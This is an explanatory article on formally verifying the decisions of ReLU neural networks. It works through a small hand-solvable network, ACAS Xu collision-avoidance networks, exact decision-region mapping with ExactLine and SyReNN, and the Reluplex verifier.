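# Verifying that neural network decisions are consistent across the input space

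## What it means for a network's decisions to be consistent

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some range, including untested ones. Its aims come from the formal verification of ordinary software, in which a program either proves that code meets its specification or finds a case where the code fails. Neural networks do not fit this approach well because they have no written rules to inspect. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) point out in *When to Trust AI* that a network is derived entirely from data and has little in common with the models that software verifiers handle.

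A neural network is a function that takes a fixed number of input values and returns a fixed number of output values, with layers of neurons in between. Each hidden neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Very often that function is ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has fixed the weights, the same input always produces the same output, so consistency concerns the network's answers to different inputs.

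The input space is the set of all inputs that a network can receive. A region is a part of that space, usually a box that gives a range for each input variable. The network outputs numbers, often scores, and its decision is the class or action that those numbers select, such as the one with the highest score. In that case, a small change in the input can change the scores without changing the decision, as long as the same class or action still has the highest score.

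A property is a statement of the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits it into an input specification, which fixes the region, and an output specification, which fixes the condition. An input in the region whose output fails the condition is a violation, or counterexample. One violation refutes the property, but testing individual inputs can prove it only if the tests cover every input in the region.

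### A network small enough to solve by hand

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, work on repair, which means changing a trained network's weights so that a violated property holds. They illustrate their method on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. As a formula it is

f(x1, x2) = 1 − 0.1 ReLU(x1 + 6 x2) − 0.1 ReLU(x1 − 6 x2),

with x1 between 0 and 8 and x2 between −1 and 1. The two output weights of −0.1 are an inference from the values that Ma and colleagues print, and the formula reproduces those values. The decision is "positive" when f is at least 0 and "negative" otherwise.

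The decision changes somewhere between the points (4, 0) and (8, 1). At (4, 0) both neurons have the value 4, so f = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the decision is positive. At (8, 1) they have the values 14 and 2, so f = 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 and the decision is negative.

The ReLUs show exactly where. Each one is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (its output is zero). A linear region is a part of the input space on which every ReLU stays on or stays off. Within it the network is an affine function, a constant plus fixed multiples of the inputs. The lines x1 = 6 x2 and x1 = −6 x2 cut the box into three linear regions:

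| Part of the box | ReLUs that are on | f in that part |
|---|---|---|
| Middle wedge: x1 at least 6 x2 and at least −6 x2 | both | 1 − 0.2 x1 |
| Top: x1 below 6 x2 | ReLU(x1 + 6 x2) only | 1 − 0.1 x1 − 0.6 x2 |
| Bottom: x1 below −6 x2 | ReLU(x1 − 6 x2) only | 1 − 0.1 x1 + 0.6 x2 |

Two neurons could give four on-off patterns, but both can be off only if x1 is negative, which the box rules out. Setting f to zero in each row gives the boundary between the decisions. The boundary follows x1 = 5 through the middle wedge, then bends at x2 = 5/6 and reaches the top edge of the box at (4, 1). The bottom half is a mirror image.

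### Why testing leaves the question open

Take the property "the decision is positive whenever x1 is at most 4". It is true of the example network. Suppose a tester checks it by evaluating the network at x1 = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with thousands of values of x2. Every test passes. Now add three neurons to the network, so that its output gains the term

−10 [ReLU(x1 − 3.4) − 2 ReLU(x1 − 3.5) + ReLU(x1 − 3.6)].

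The bracket is zero up to x1 = 3.4, rises to 0.1 at 3.5, returns to zero at 3.6 and stays there. This lowers the output at (3.5, 0) from 0.3 to −0.7 and makes the decision negative in a thin strip across the box. The altered network and the original return identical numbers at all of the tester's points, so no one could tell from the test log that the property holds for the original but fails for the altered network.

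That strip is artificial, and a trained network may well contain nothing like it, but the tests alone cannot show this. A finer grid can still miss strips narrower than its spacing, and the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. Testing 100 values for each of five inputs already takes ten billion points. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the possible inputs are finite in number, but five 32-bit numbers allow about 10^48 combinations, which is too many to test. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call standard testing fundamentally insufficient for safety-critical uses because a test checks one input vector and establishes nothing certain about the rest of the admissible set.

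### ACAS Xu

Among real systems, researchers have most often tried to close this gap on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses measurements of an encounter between the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder) to issue one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four advise a weak left or weak right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or strong right turn, at 3 degrees per second.

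The designers computed scores for the advisories in advance and stored them in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table has 120 million grid points with five scores each and takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified avionics. Julian, Lopez and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, training a neural network to approximate the table with about a thousandth of the storage.

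An array of 45 small networks later replaced the single one, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. Seven variables define an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only a few fixed values, and each combination of these values has its own network. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and it outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

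These networks are a research prototype. The standardised system takes its advisories from lookup tables, as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains. Work on deploying the wider ACAS X family continues, and AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* covers recent trials around an airport in California. The prototype networks have nonetheless become a standard test case, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still list them among the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

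The table gives every encounter the scores of the nearest grid point, so checking all 120 million entries would cover every case. The network that replaces it also computes new scores between grid points, so checking the grid points alone is not enough. The original proposal for the single network relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, in which the network outperformed the table. Katz and colleagues consider simulation on that scale insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

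### Three kinds of consistency

The simplest requirement is that the decision stay the same throughout a region. Its best-known form is local robustness, which requires the same decision everywhere in a small box or ball around one input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also define the maximal safe radius, the radius of the largest such neighbourhood in which the decision never changes. For the example network at (4, 0), the decision stays positive as long as neither input changes by more than 6/7, or about 0.86. Varying x1 alone would give a limit of 1, because the nearest corner of the boundary can be reached only by changing both inputs together. In ACAS Xu, one such requirement is that a network output "strong right" whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

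Often people want the decision to change within a region, but only where a written rule requires it. Suppose the rule for the example network is "positive if x1 is at most 5, negative otherwise". The network follows this rule except in two thin triangles by the top and bottom edges, where the boundary bends inwards. At (4.5, 1), for example, the rule requires a positive decision, but f is −0.05. The violation rate is the share of a region's volume on which a property fails, here 1/96, or about 1%. People also compute it as a share of grid points, which can give a quite different figure. Of the 27 points in the box with whole-number coordinates, two fail, or about 7%.

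A rule can allow more than one decision at each point. For example, one ACAS Xu property applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". It allows "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, and forbids the other three advisories.

Consistency can also mean that a network makes matching decisions on related inputs. This is a relational property, one that compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs, so no single input can violate it. Monotonicity, for example, requires that an output never decrease (or never increase) when an input increases. Fairness, in the sense of equal treatment of similar people, is another relational property. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference from local robustness by the number of inputs that vary. Local robustness fixes a reference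 input and lets one other input vary around it. In global robustness, both inputs range over the whole region, and whenever they are within a distance ε of each other, a given output may differ by at most δ.

The example network meets some of these demands and fails others. Its decision changes inside the box, so it fails the demand for one decision throughout. It does treat mirror-image inputs alike, since replacing x2 with −x2 only swaps its two neurons, and its output never rises as x1 grows. It is also globally robust, because changing each input by at most ε changes the output by at most 0.7ε. This bound on the raw output does not guarantee that close inputs get the same decision. For example, the points (5, 0) and (5.01, 0) have outputs of 0 and −0.002 but fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Requiring the same decision for every pair of close inputs would not fix this, because a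 chain of small steps connects any two points of a box, and the whole box would then have to get the same decision.

### Consistent and still wrong

Consistency is useful only within a region where the decision should stay the same. A collision-avoidance network that returned "clear of conflict" for every encounter would be perfectly consistent, but it would not warn aircraft that were about to collide. People can also misjudge where the decision should stay the same, and so choose the wrong region.

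In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier for handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, its decision stays correct by the original label under any alteration that changes no pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for alterations within that limit that make people see a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The proof was valid, but the region around each image was so large that it included images of other digits, for which the classifier should have changed its decision.

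Properties for ACAS Xu can be faulty in a similar way. One of them requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Katz and colleagues found violations on 35 networks, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. More broadly, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that such properties are sanity checks on single advisories. They don't establish that two aircraft will stay apart, which depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between.

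### Programs that check properties

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property for every input in a region or to find a violation. A falsifier only searches for violations, by random sampling or by following the slope of the output downhill, and failing to find one does not prove the property. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they return "unknown" for some properties.

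The usual reason is how they save computation. Bound propagation carries a range for the inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that contains every possible output. In the example, both x1 + 6 x2 and x1 − 6 x2 lie between −6 and 14, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 14, and f lies between 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and 1. That range is correct but too wide, because the first neuron reaches 14 only at x2 = 1 and the second only at x2 = −1. The true minimum of f is −0.6, so f stays above −1 everywhere, but the bound of −1.8 can't prove it. Some verifiers in this position return a suspected counterexample, which may be a false alarm. Fukuda and colleagues note that running it through the network shows whether it really violates the property.

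When the bounds cannot settle a problem, branch and bound splits it into smaller problems and bounds each one. If the range of x2 is cut into four equal parts, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.9 in every part, which proves that f stays above −1 on the whole box. Verifiers can also split on a neuron, treating the cases "on" and "off" separately. Four pieces were enough for two neurons, but 300 neurons can require a huge number of pieces, and Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that verification is NP-hard in general.

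## Drawing the decision regions of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A verifier can only check properties that someone has written down. Engineers who want to see what a network does before they have a list of properties usually plot its decisions. For ACAS Xu, the usual plot is a map seen from above, with the ownship at the centre. Each point is a possible position of the intruder, and its colour shows the network's advisory for that position. Position accounts for two of the network's five inputs, and the other three (the intruder's heading and the two speeds) stay fixed across the map.

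The simplest way to map the decision regions is to run the network on a grid of positions and colour each point by its advisory. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe this as the standard practice and draw such a map themselves. Their map looks sensible, with advisories that are roughly symmetric between left and right and mostly turn the ownship away from a close intruder. But the colours between the grid points are guesses, and it is hard to know in advance how fine the grid must be. When Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the advisories along whole lines instead, they found zones of odd advice that the grid had missed.

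### Following a line through the network

ExactLine takes two inputs, Q and R, and computes the network's output at every point on the straight line between them. This is possible because a ReLU network is affine within each linear region, and a line segment passes through only finitely many of those regions. Once the algorithm has found where the segment crosses from one region into the next, a finite list of points describes the output along the whole segment.

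Consider a single layer of ReLUs. As the input moves from Q to R at a steady pace, the number entering each ReLU also changes at a steady pace, from some value q at the start to some value r at the end. It can therefore pass through zero at most once, and it does so at the fraction

α = −q / (r − q)

of the way from Q to R. If α lies between 0 and 1, the ReLU switches on or off at that point. Otherwise it stays on or stays off along the whole segment. ExactLine computes α for every neuron in the layer, keeps the crossings that fall on the segment and sorts them by distance from Q. No ReLU switches between neighbouring crossings, so the layer is affine on each piece.

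The inputs to the next layer change at a constant rate within each piece, but the rate differs between pieces. The same formula therefore applies to each piece separately, and may split it into smaller ones. After the last layer, the whole network is affine on every piece, so linear interpolation between its outputs at the two ends gives its output anywhere on the piece. The decision changes where the two leading scores are equal, and solving one linear equation finds that point within a piece.

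Along the line x2 = 1 from (0, 1) to (8, 1) in the example network, the input to ReLU(x1 − 6 x2) rises from −6 to 2. It reaches zero at α = 6/8, so this neuron switches on at x1 = 6. The input to ReLU(x1 + 6 x2) rises from 6 to 14, and its α of −6/8 is outside the segment, so this neuron stays on throughout. The line therefore has two pieces, and f is 0.4 at x1 = 0, −0.2 at x1 = 6 and −0.6 at x1 = 8. The output falls by 0.1 per unit of x1 before x1 = 6 and by 0.2 per unit after it. The decision changes at x1 = 4, where f reaches zero two-thirds of the way along the first piece.

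Along x2 = 0, both neurons receive x1, which is never negative in the box, so f has only one linear piece. Along this piece, f falls from 1 to −0.6, and the decision changes at x1 = 5.

Suppose the output f fed into a second layer with one ReLU. On the line x2 = 1, its input falls from 0.4 to −0.2 over the piece from x1 = 0 to x1 = 6. The formula gives α = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which puts a new cut at x1 = 4. From x1 = 6 to x1 = 8 the input stays negative, so that piece needs no cut.

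ExactLine also finds the fault in the altered example network that passed every test at whole-number values of x1. The network's three extra neurons switch at x1 = 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. Along x2 = 0, the outputs at those points are 0.32, −0.7 and 0.28, so by interpolation the strip of negative decisions lies between about 3.43 and 3.57. The weights determine where the neurons switch, so no one has to guess where to look.

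The number of pieces can grow with each layer. A layer of d neurons can cut a piece in at most d places, which leaves d + 1 pieces, so l layers produce at most (d + 1)^l. Sotoudeh and Thakur write this bound as O(d^l). For an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 neurons, the bound is about 18 billion, far below the 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off patterns that 300 neurons could form in principle. Real networks produce far fewer pieces than the bound allows, since most neurons never switch between on and off along a given line. The algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. It took over an hour on very large image classifiers, mainly because of their max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each group.

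### From lines to whole maps

A complete map must cover every point of a two-dimensional region. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) extended the method to such regions, and *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) turned it into an open-source tool.

The algorithm starts from a polygon and keeps an ordered list of its corners. For each neuron in a layer, it computes the ReLU's input at every corner. If the input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the line where the ReLU switches cuts the polygon in two. That line crosses two edges, and the crossing formula gives the new corner on each. The algorithm keeps cutting until no ReLU in the layer switches inside any polygon, then moves to the next layer.

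For the example network, the starting polygon is the whole box. The value of x1 + 6 x2 is −6 at the corner (0, −1) and positive at the other three corners, so a cut from (0, 0) to (6, −1) separates the bottom triangle. Similarly, x1 − 6 x2 gives a cut from (0, 0) to (6, 1), which separates the top triangle. The two cuts give the three linear regions found earlier by hand. An affine function on a polygon takes its lowest and highest values at corners, and the lowest value of f at any corner here is −0.6, so f stays above −1 on the whole box. Bound propagation could prove this only after splitting the box into four parts.

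Colouring the map means finding every input that leads to a given decision. Computer scientists call this set the weakest precondition of the decision. A precondition is any set of inputs that all lead to the decision, and the weakest is the largest such set. Within one polygon, the inputs for which a given advisory has the best score satisfy a few linear inequalities, so they form a smaller polygon. These smaller polygons together make up the advisory's weakest precondition, and a map of ACAS Xu shows the five weakest preconditions in five colours. In the example network, the weakest precondition of "positive" is the hexagon with corners (0, −1), (4, −1), (5, −5/6), (5, 5/6), (4, 1) and (0, 1).

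Sotoudeh and Thakur timed the calculation on eight maps of an ACAS Xu network, each with a different combination of heading and speeds. They compared it with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that computes upper and lower limits for each score. The map stays blank wherever those limits do not determine which advisory has the best score. When they ran DeepPoly on the whole region, the entire map stayed blank, so they divided the region into equal cells and ran it on each cell.

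| Method | Pieces per map | Seconds per map | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polygons | 30,769 to 38,965 | 10.2 to 13.0 | complete |
| DeepPoly, 25 × 25 cells | 625 | 8.2 to 9.8 | mostly blank in the area of interest |
| DeepPoly, 55 × 55 cells | 3,025 | 39.0 to 46.7 | a mediocre approximation |
| DeepPoly, 100 × 100 cells | 10,000 | 127.5 to 152.5 | usable but still imprecise |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepPoly. As Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, it was designed to answer yes-or-no questions about small regions in which many inputs vary, not to draw large two-dimensional maps.

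### What the grid had missed

The first odd zone appeared in a head-on encounter in which only the distance to the intruder varied. Over a range of distances, the advisory was "weak left", except for a stretch in the middle where it was "strong left". Sotoudeh and Thakur's plot of samples along the same line did not show this stretch because the samples were too far apart.

They then overlaid many lines on one map, some at a constant angle from the ownship and others at a constant distance. This revealed more patches of strong turns in areas of weak turns, and an area behind the ownship where an intruder on the left can lead to "weak left", a turn towards the intruder. On the two-dimensional maps, this area is a continuous band behind and to the left of the ownship, and the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" is not symmetric.

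A finer grid would also have shown these zones, but nothing in the coarse map suggested a need for one. The map looked plausible, and its rough symmetry probably made it more convincing than it should have been.

The importance of the zones is less clear. A strong left turn in place of a weak one is at least in the same direction. A turn towards the intruder is harder to defend, though an intruder behind the ownship may pose no threat if it is slower or flying away. The maps also do not show where the zones come from. The network imitates a lookup table, which could contain the same band. Sotoudeh and Thakur treated the zones as faults and changed some of the network's weights to remove them.

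### Averages computed from samples

ExactLine also made it possible to measure the sampling error in integrated gradients, a widely used method for estimating how much each input, such as a pixel, contributed to a network's output. The method averages the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the image in question. It then multiplies each input's average by the total change in that input. In practice, people estimated the average from gradients at 20 to 1,000 evenly spaced points.

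The gradient is constant within each piece found by ExactLine, so computing the exact average requires only one gradient per piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the exact and sampled results for three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average errors in the sampled results were 24.95%, 24.05% and 45.34%.

These errors occurred even with the usually recommended number of samples, which is enough for the contributions to add up to roughly the change in the output. Individual contributions can be wrong even when their sum is about right, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

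Taking a few more samples does not always improve the estimate either. On the example network's line from (0, 1) to (8, 1), the exact contribution of x1 is −1. With each sample taken at the left end of its interval, five samples give −0.96, six give −0.93 and seven give −0.91. The estimate gets worse because only one sample in each case falls beyond the kink at x1 = 6, and its weight shrinks as the number of samples grows. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw similar behaviour on real images, where five samples could be very accurate while four or six were poor.

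They then looked for the number of samples needed to bring the error below 5% and keep it there for the next five sample sizes. The three networks needed an average of 137, 150 and 269 samples, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each interval, reduced these averages to 92, 92 and 223. The exact calculation needed between about 2,600 and 14,000 gradients. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the official software for integrated gradients later switched to the trapezoidal rule as a result.

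Sampling can be an efficient way to estimate an average, provided that someone has checked how many samples it takes, because a narrow piece of the line contributes little to the average. It is riskier for a decision map, because the samples can miss a narrow band with the wrong advisory, and that band may be what the engineer needs to find. How many samples are enough to estimate the size of such a band is a separate statistical question.

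### What lies off the slice

An exact map covers every point in its slice but no point outside it, and each ACAS Xu map fixes three of the five inputs. Drawing one map for each combination of 100 headings, 100 ownship speeds and 100 intruder speeds would require a million maps. At the average speed in the timings above, this would take more than four months for just one of the 45 networks. The speeds and headings between the chosen values would still be unchecked.

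Nearby slices often look alike, but they don't have to. When Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a second map with both aircraft flying 50 kilometres per hour faster, it also had an out-of-place "strong left" zone. In the altered example network, however, the line x1 = 2 runs from the bottom of the box to the top without touching the faulty strip, so an exact analysis of that line would not reveal the fault.

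This limitation does not apply to a network with only two inputs, because a two-dimensional map can cover its whole input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped a network that balances an upright pendulum using only the pendulum's angle and speed of rotation. They computed every state that the pendulum could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. After about half an hour of computation, they reached the 51st step and found a starting state from which the pendulum leaves its safe range. The verifier Reluplex had to start from scratch for each number of steps and completed two steps in an hour.

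The computation needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions in the slice. A layer of 50 neurons can cut a line into at most 51 pieces and a flat region into at most 1,276. In a five-dimensional box, such as the full input region of an ACAS Xu network, the same layer can produce almost 2.4 million pieces, and five more layers follow. Higher-dimensional pieces are also harder to store. A polygon can be stored as an ordered list of corners, because each edge joins two neighbours in the list. Sotoudeh and Thakur know of no equally compact way to describe shapes in higher dimensions. They tried versions of their algorithm that track every face of each shape, but the overhead was too large.

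For higher dimensions, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, describe each linear region by a set of linear inequalities instead of a list of corners. Starting from one region, their program uses linear programming, a standard way to optimise a quantity under linear inequalities, to find which faces lead to a neighbouring region. It crosses each of these faces and repeats the search until it has visited every region in the chosen part of the input space. It does this layer by layer, subdividing the regions of one layer to obtain those of the next. The search does not rely on sampling, which Wei and colleagues consider unreliable because it can systematically miss small regions near the decision boundary. But the program must still visit every region, so its work grows with the number of regions.

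The polygons are exact only up to rounding error, because these programs use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can move the corners slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repeating the calculation at higher precision where that matters. The method also requires a network made of affine pieces. Many networks use smooth, curved functions such as tanh, which no finite set of affine pieces can reproduce. For the pendulum, Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced tanh with a version made of three straight segments, so their result applies to the modified network.

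### Maps of image classifiers

People draw similar maps for image classifiers, which have far more inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and a flat map can vary only two combinations of them at a time.

One common choice is the plane through three images. If the images are A, B and C, each point on the plane is A + s(B − A) + t(C − A) for some s and t, and its colour shows the class the network assigns to it. Most such maps are made by evaluating the network on a grid of values of s and t. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) draws them exactly, by a method much like the polygon-cutting one. Computing 1,000 linear regions took about seven minutes for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues replaced max-pooling in their VGG networks with simpler operations, so those maps describe a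 modified design.

The main problem with these maps is that nearly every point, apart from the three original images, is a blend of those images that a classifier may never receive in use. The size of a coloured area is therefore a poor guide to how common that decision is among real photographs. The blends can still be informative. On a map for handwritten digits, Humayun and colleagues took points from the boundary between "2" and "3" and found that some clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

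A map can also mislead because it shows only part of a plane. Humayun and colleagues followed a network as it learned to tell two kinds of cat apart. Between the 100th and 150th rounds of training, the decision boundary left the plotted part of one plane. A viewer who saw only that map might wrongly conclude that the network had stopped distinguishing the two classes.

A simpler alternative is to examine the lines between pairs of images. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that most such lines cross the decision boundary once, and that multiple crossings are more common between test images than between training images. The results come from sampled points on each line, so they could miss narrow crossings.

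ExactLine suggests that networks could have many such details. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from test images to slightly altered copies that the networks misclassified. Even these short lines passed through many linear pieces. The gradients along them differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the network's behaviour at the image poorly predicted its behaviour a short distance away.

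Another kind of map starts from a single image and moves away from it in two directions. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), one direction is the gradient of the classifier's error, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and the other is perpendicular to it. The map has 41 × 41 points. Any pixel value outside the permitted range is replaced with the nearest permitted value. This keeps the inputs valid but shifts them off the plane, so distances on the map are inaccurate at those points.

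Some maps are projections, which reduce each image to two coordinates and plot it there, rather than showing a plane in the input space. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with projections: different inputs can land on the same point, distances are distorted, and a point on the map can't be traced back to a unique input.

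The example network illustrates the first of these problems. If a map kept only x1, the points (4.5, 0) and (4.5, 1) would both be plotted at 4.5. The network's decision is positive for one and negative for the other, so no single colour at 4.5 would be right for both. A true slice avoids this because each of its points is a single input.

Paiton and colleagues therefore use slices. To choose the directions, they searched for the smallest alteration to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that changes the decision, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. The alterations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the 50th direction in a normally trained network, but at around the 20th in a network trained to resist such alterations.

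They also tested random combinations of the directions they had found. The boundary was usually close in these directions too, although on some slices it was much further away. A map that shows an image far from the boundary is therefore weak evidence that small changes to the image won't change the network's decision, since any single map omits nearly all of these directions. The measured distances are upper bounds, because the search is approximate and the true boundary may be closer.

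## Proving properties of the aircraft network over a whole region

An exact map covers only two of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs. A verifier can handle all five at once because it only checks whether any point in the region violates one property, rather than finding the decision at every point.

A small calculation on the example network shows how a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Where both ReLUs are on, f = 1 − 0.2 x1. Suppose the region allows x1 up to 4. A negative decision would require 1 − 0.2 x1 < 0, which means x1 > 5. Since x1 is at most 4, no input in this part of the region gets a negative decision. The proof shows that the conditions for a violation contradict each other, which makes testing individual inputs unnecessary.

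Verifiers apply the same reasoning to larger networks. They write the region, the network's calculations and the failure of the property as constraints on unknown numbers. If some set of numbers satisfies every constraint, the input values in that set violate the property. If the verifier shows that no such set exists, it has proved the property.

### Three of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Each limits the distance to the intruder (ρ, in feet), the angle to it (θ), its heading relative to the ownship's (ψ), or the speeds of the two aircraft (v_own and v_int, in feet per second). Angles are in radians and are measured anticlockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left.

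| Property | Region | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3: no "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| 7: no strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; θ and ψ from −π to π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | neither strong turn has the lowest score |
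| 8: after "weak left", with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | one of those two advisories has the lowest score |

Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs. Property 3 restricts each input to a fraction of its range, and multiplying the five fractions gives a region with about one forty-millionth the volume of property 7's.

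Every entry in the table can be written as linear inequalities. A violation of property 3, for example, is a point in the region where the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. Property 7 can fail in two ways, so a verifier can search once for a point where "strong left" scores lowest and once for a point where "strong right" does.

### How Reluplex searches

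The weighted sums inside the network are linear too, so the ReLUs are the only obstacle. Without them, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, could determine whether the constraints have a solution. It keeps all the equations true while it moves any variable that is outside its permitted range back inside. This changes other variables, which may then leave their own ranges, so the method continues until every variable is in range or it finds one that it cannot bring back. If it finds such a variable, the constraints have no solution.

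Simplex can handle a ReLU once it is fixed as on or off, because each case is linear. With 300 neurons, trying every combination could take 2^300 runs, so Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", puts off fixing the ReLUs for as long as it can. It uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows an output value that doesn't match the input.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate Reluplex on a network with one input v and output ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and, to keep the sum correct, also raises the first ReLU's result to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match its result, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well. This makes v = 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5. The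 second ReLU's result is already 0, as it should be. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found an answer without trying the on and off cases of either neuron.

Reluplex sometimes keeps correcting the same ReLU without making progress, so after five corrections it splits the problem and examines the on and off cases separately. A split also narrows the ranges of other variables. Once the range of a ReLU's input no longer includes both positive and negative values, that ReLU is fixed on or off and needs no split of its own. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. When a contradiction appears, the program works out which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the program can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

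### Ten days of computing in 2017

General-purpose solvers performed poorly on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries, allowing four hours per query. All eight queries had solutions. The most successful of the five solved three queries, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties were much harder to check. Some applied to one network and others to dozens, which made 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex proved 130 of them, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. The 166 answers took about 244 hours in total. Property 4, which concerns an intruder ahead that is flying away more slowly than the ownship, took an average of five minutes per network. Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, took 50 hours on a single network.

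The violation of property 8 exposed a real fault. At the input Reluplex found, the network's advisory did not match the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The proof time depended heavily on the size of the region. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary points. At one of them, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by at most 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, it needed about four hours.

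Reluplex's mathematical rules are sound and complete, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the answers but don't guarantee that they are right.

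### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a violation exists is an NP-complete problem. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for all of them. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

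Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", each of which needs at least one true entry. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then one neuron can check a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

This gives 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. For a negated variable such as "not c", the network uses 1 − c. The results for all n clauses add up to n exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. A verifier that can tell whether the network's output ever reaches n can therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

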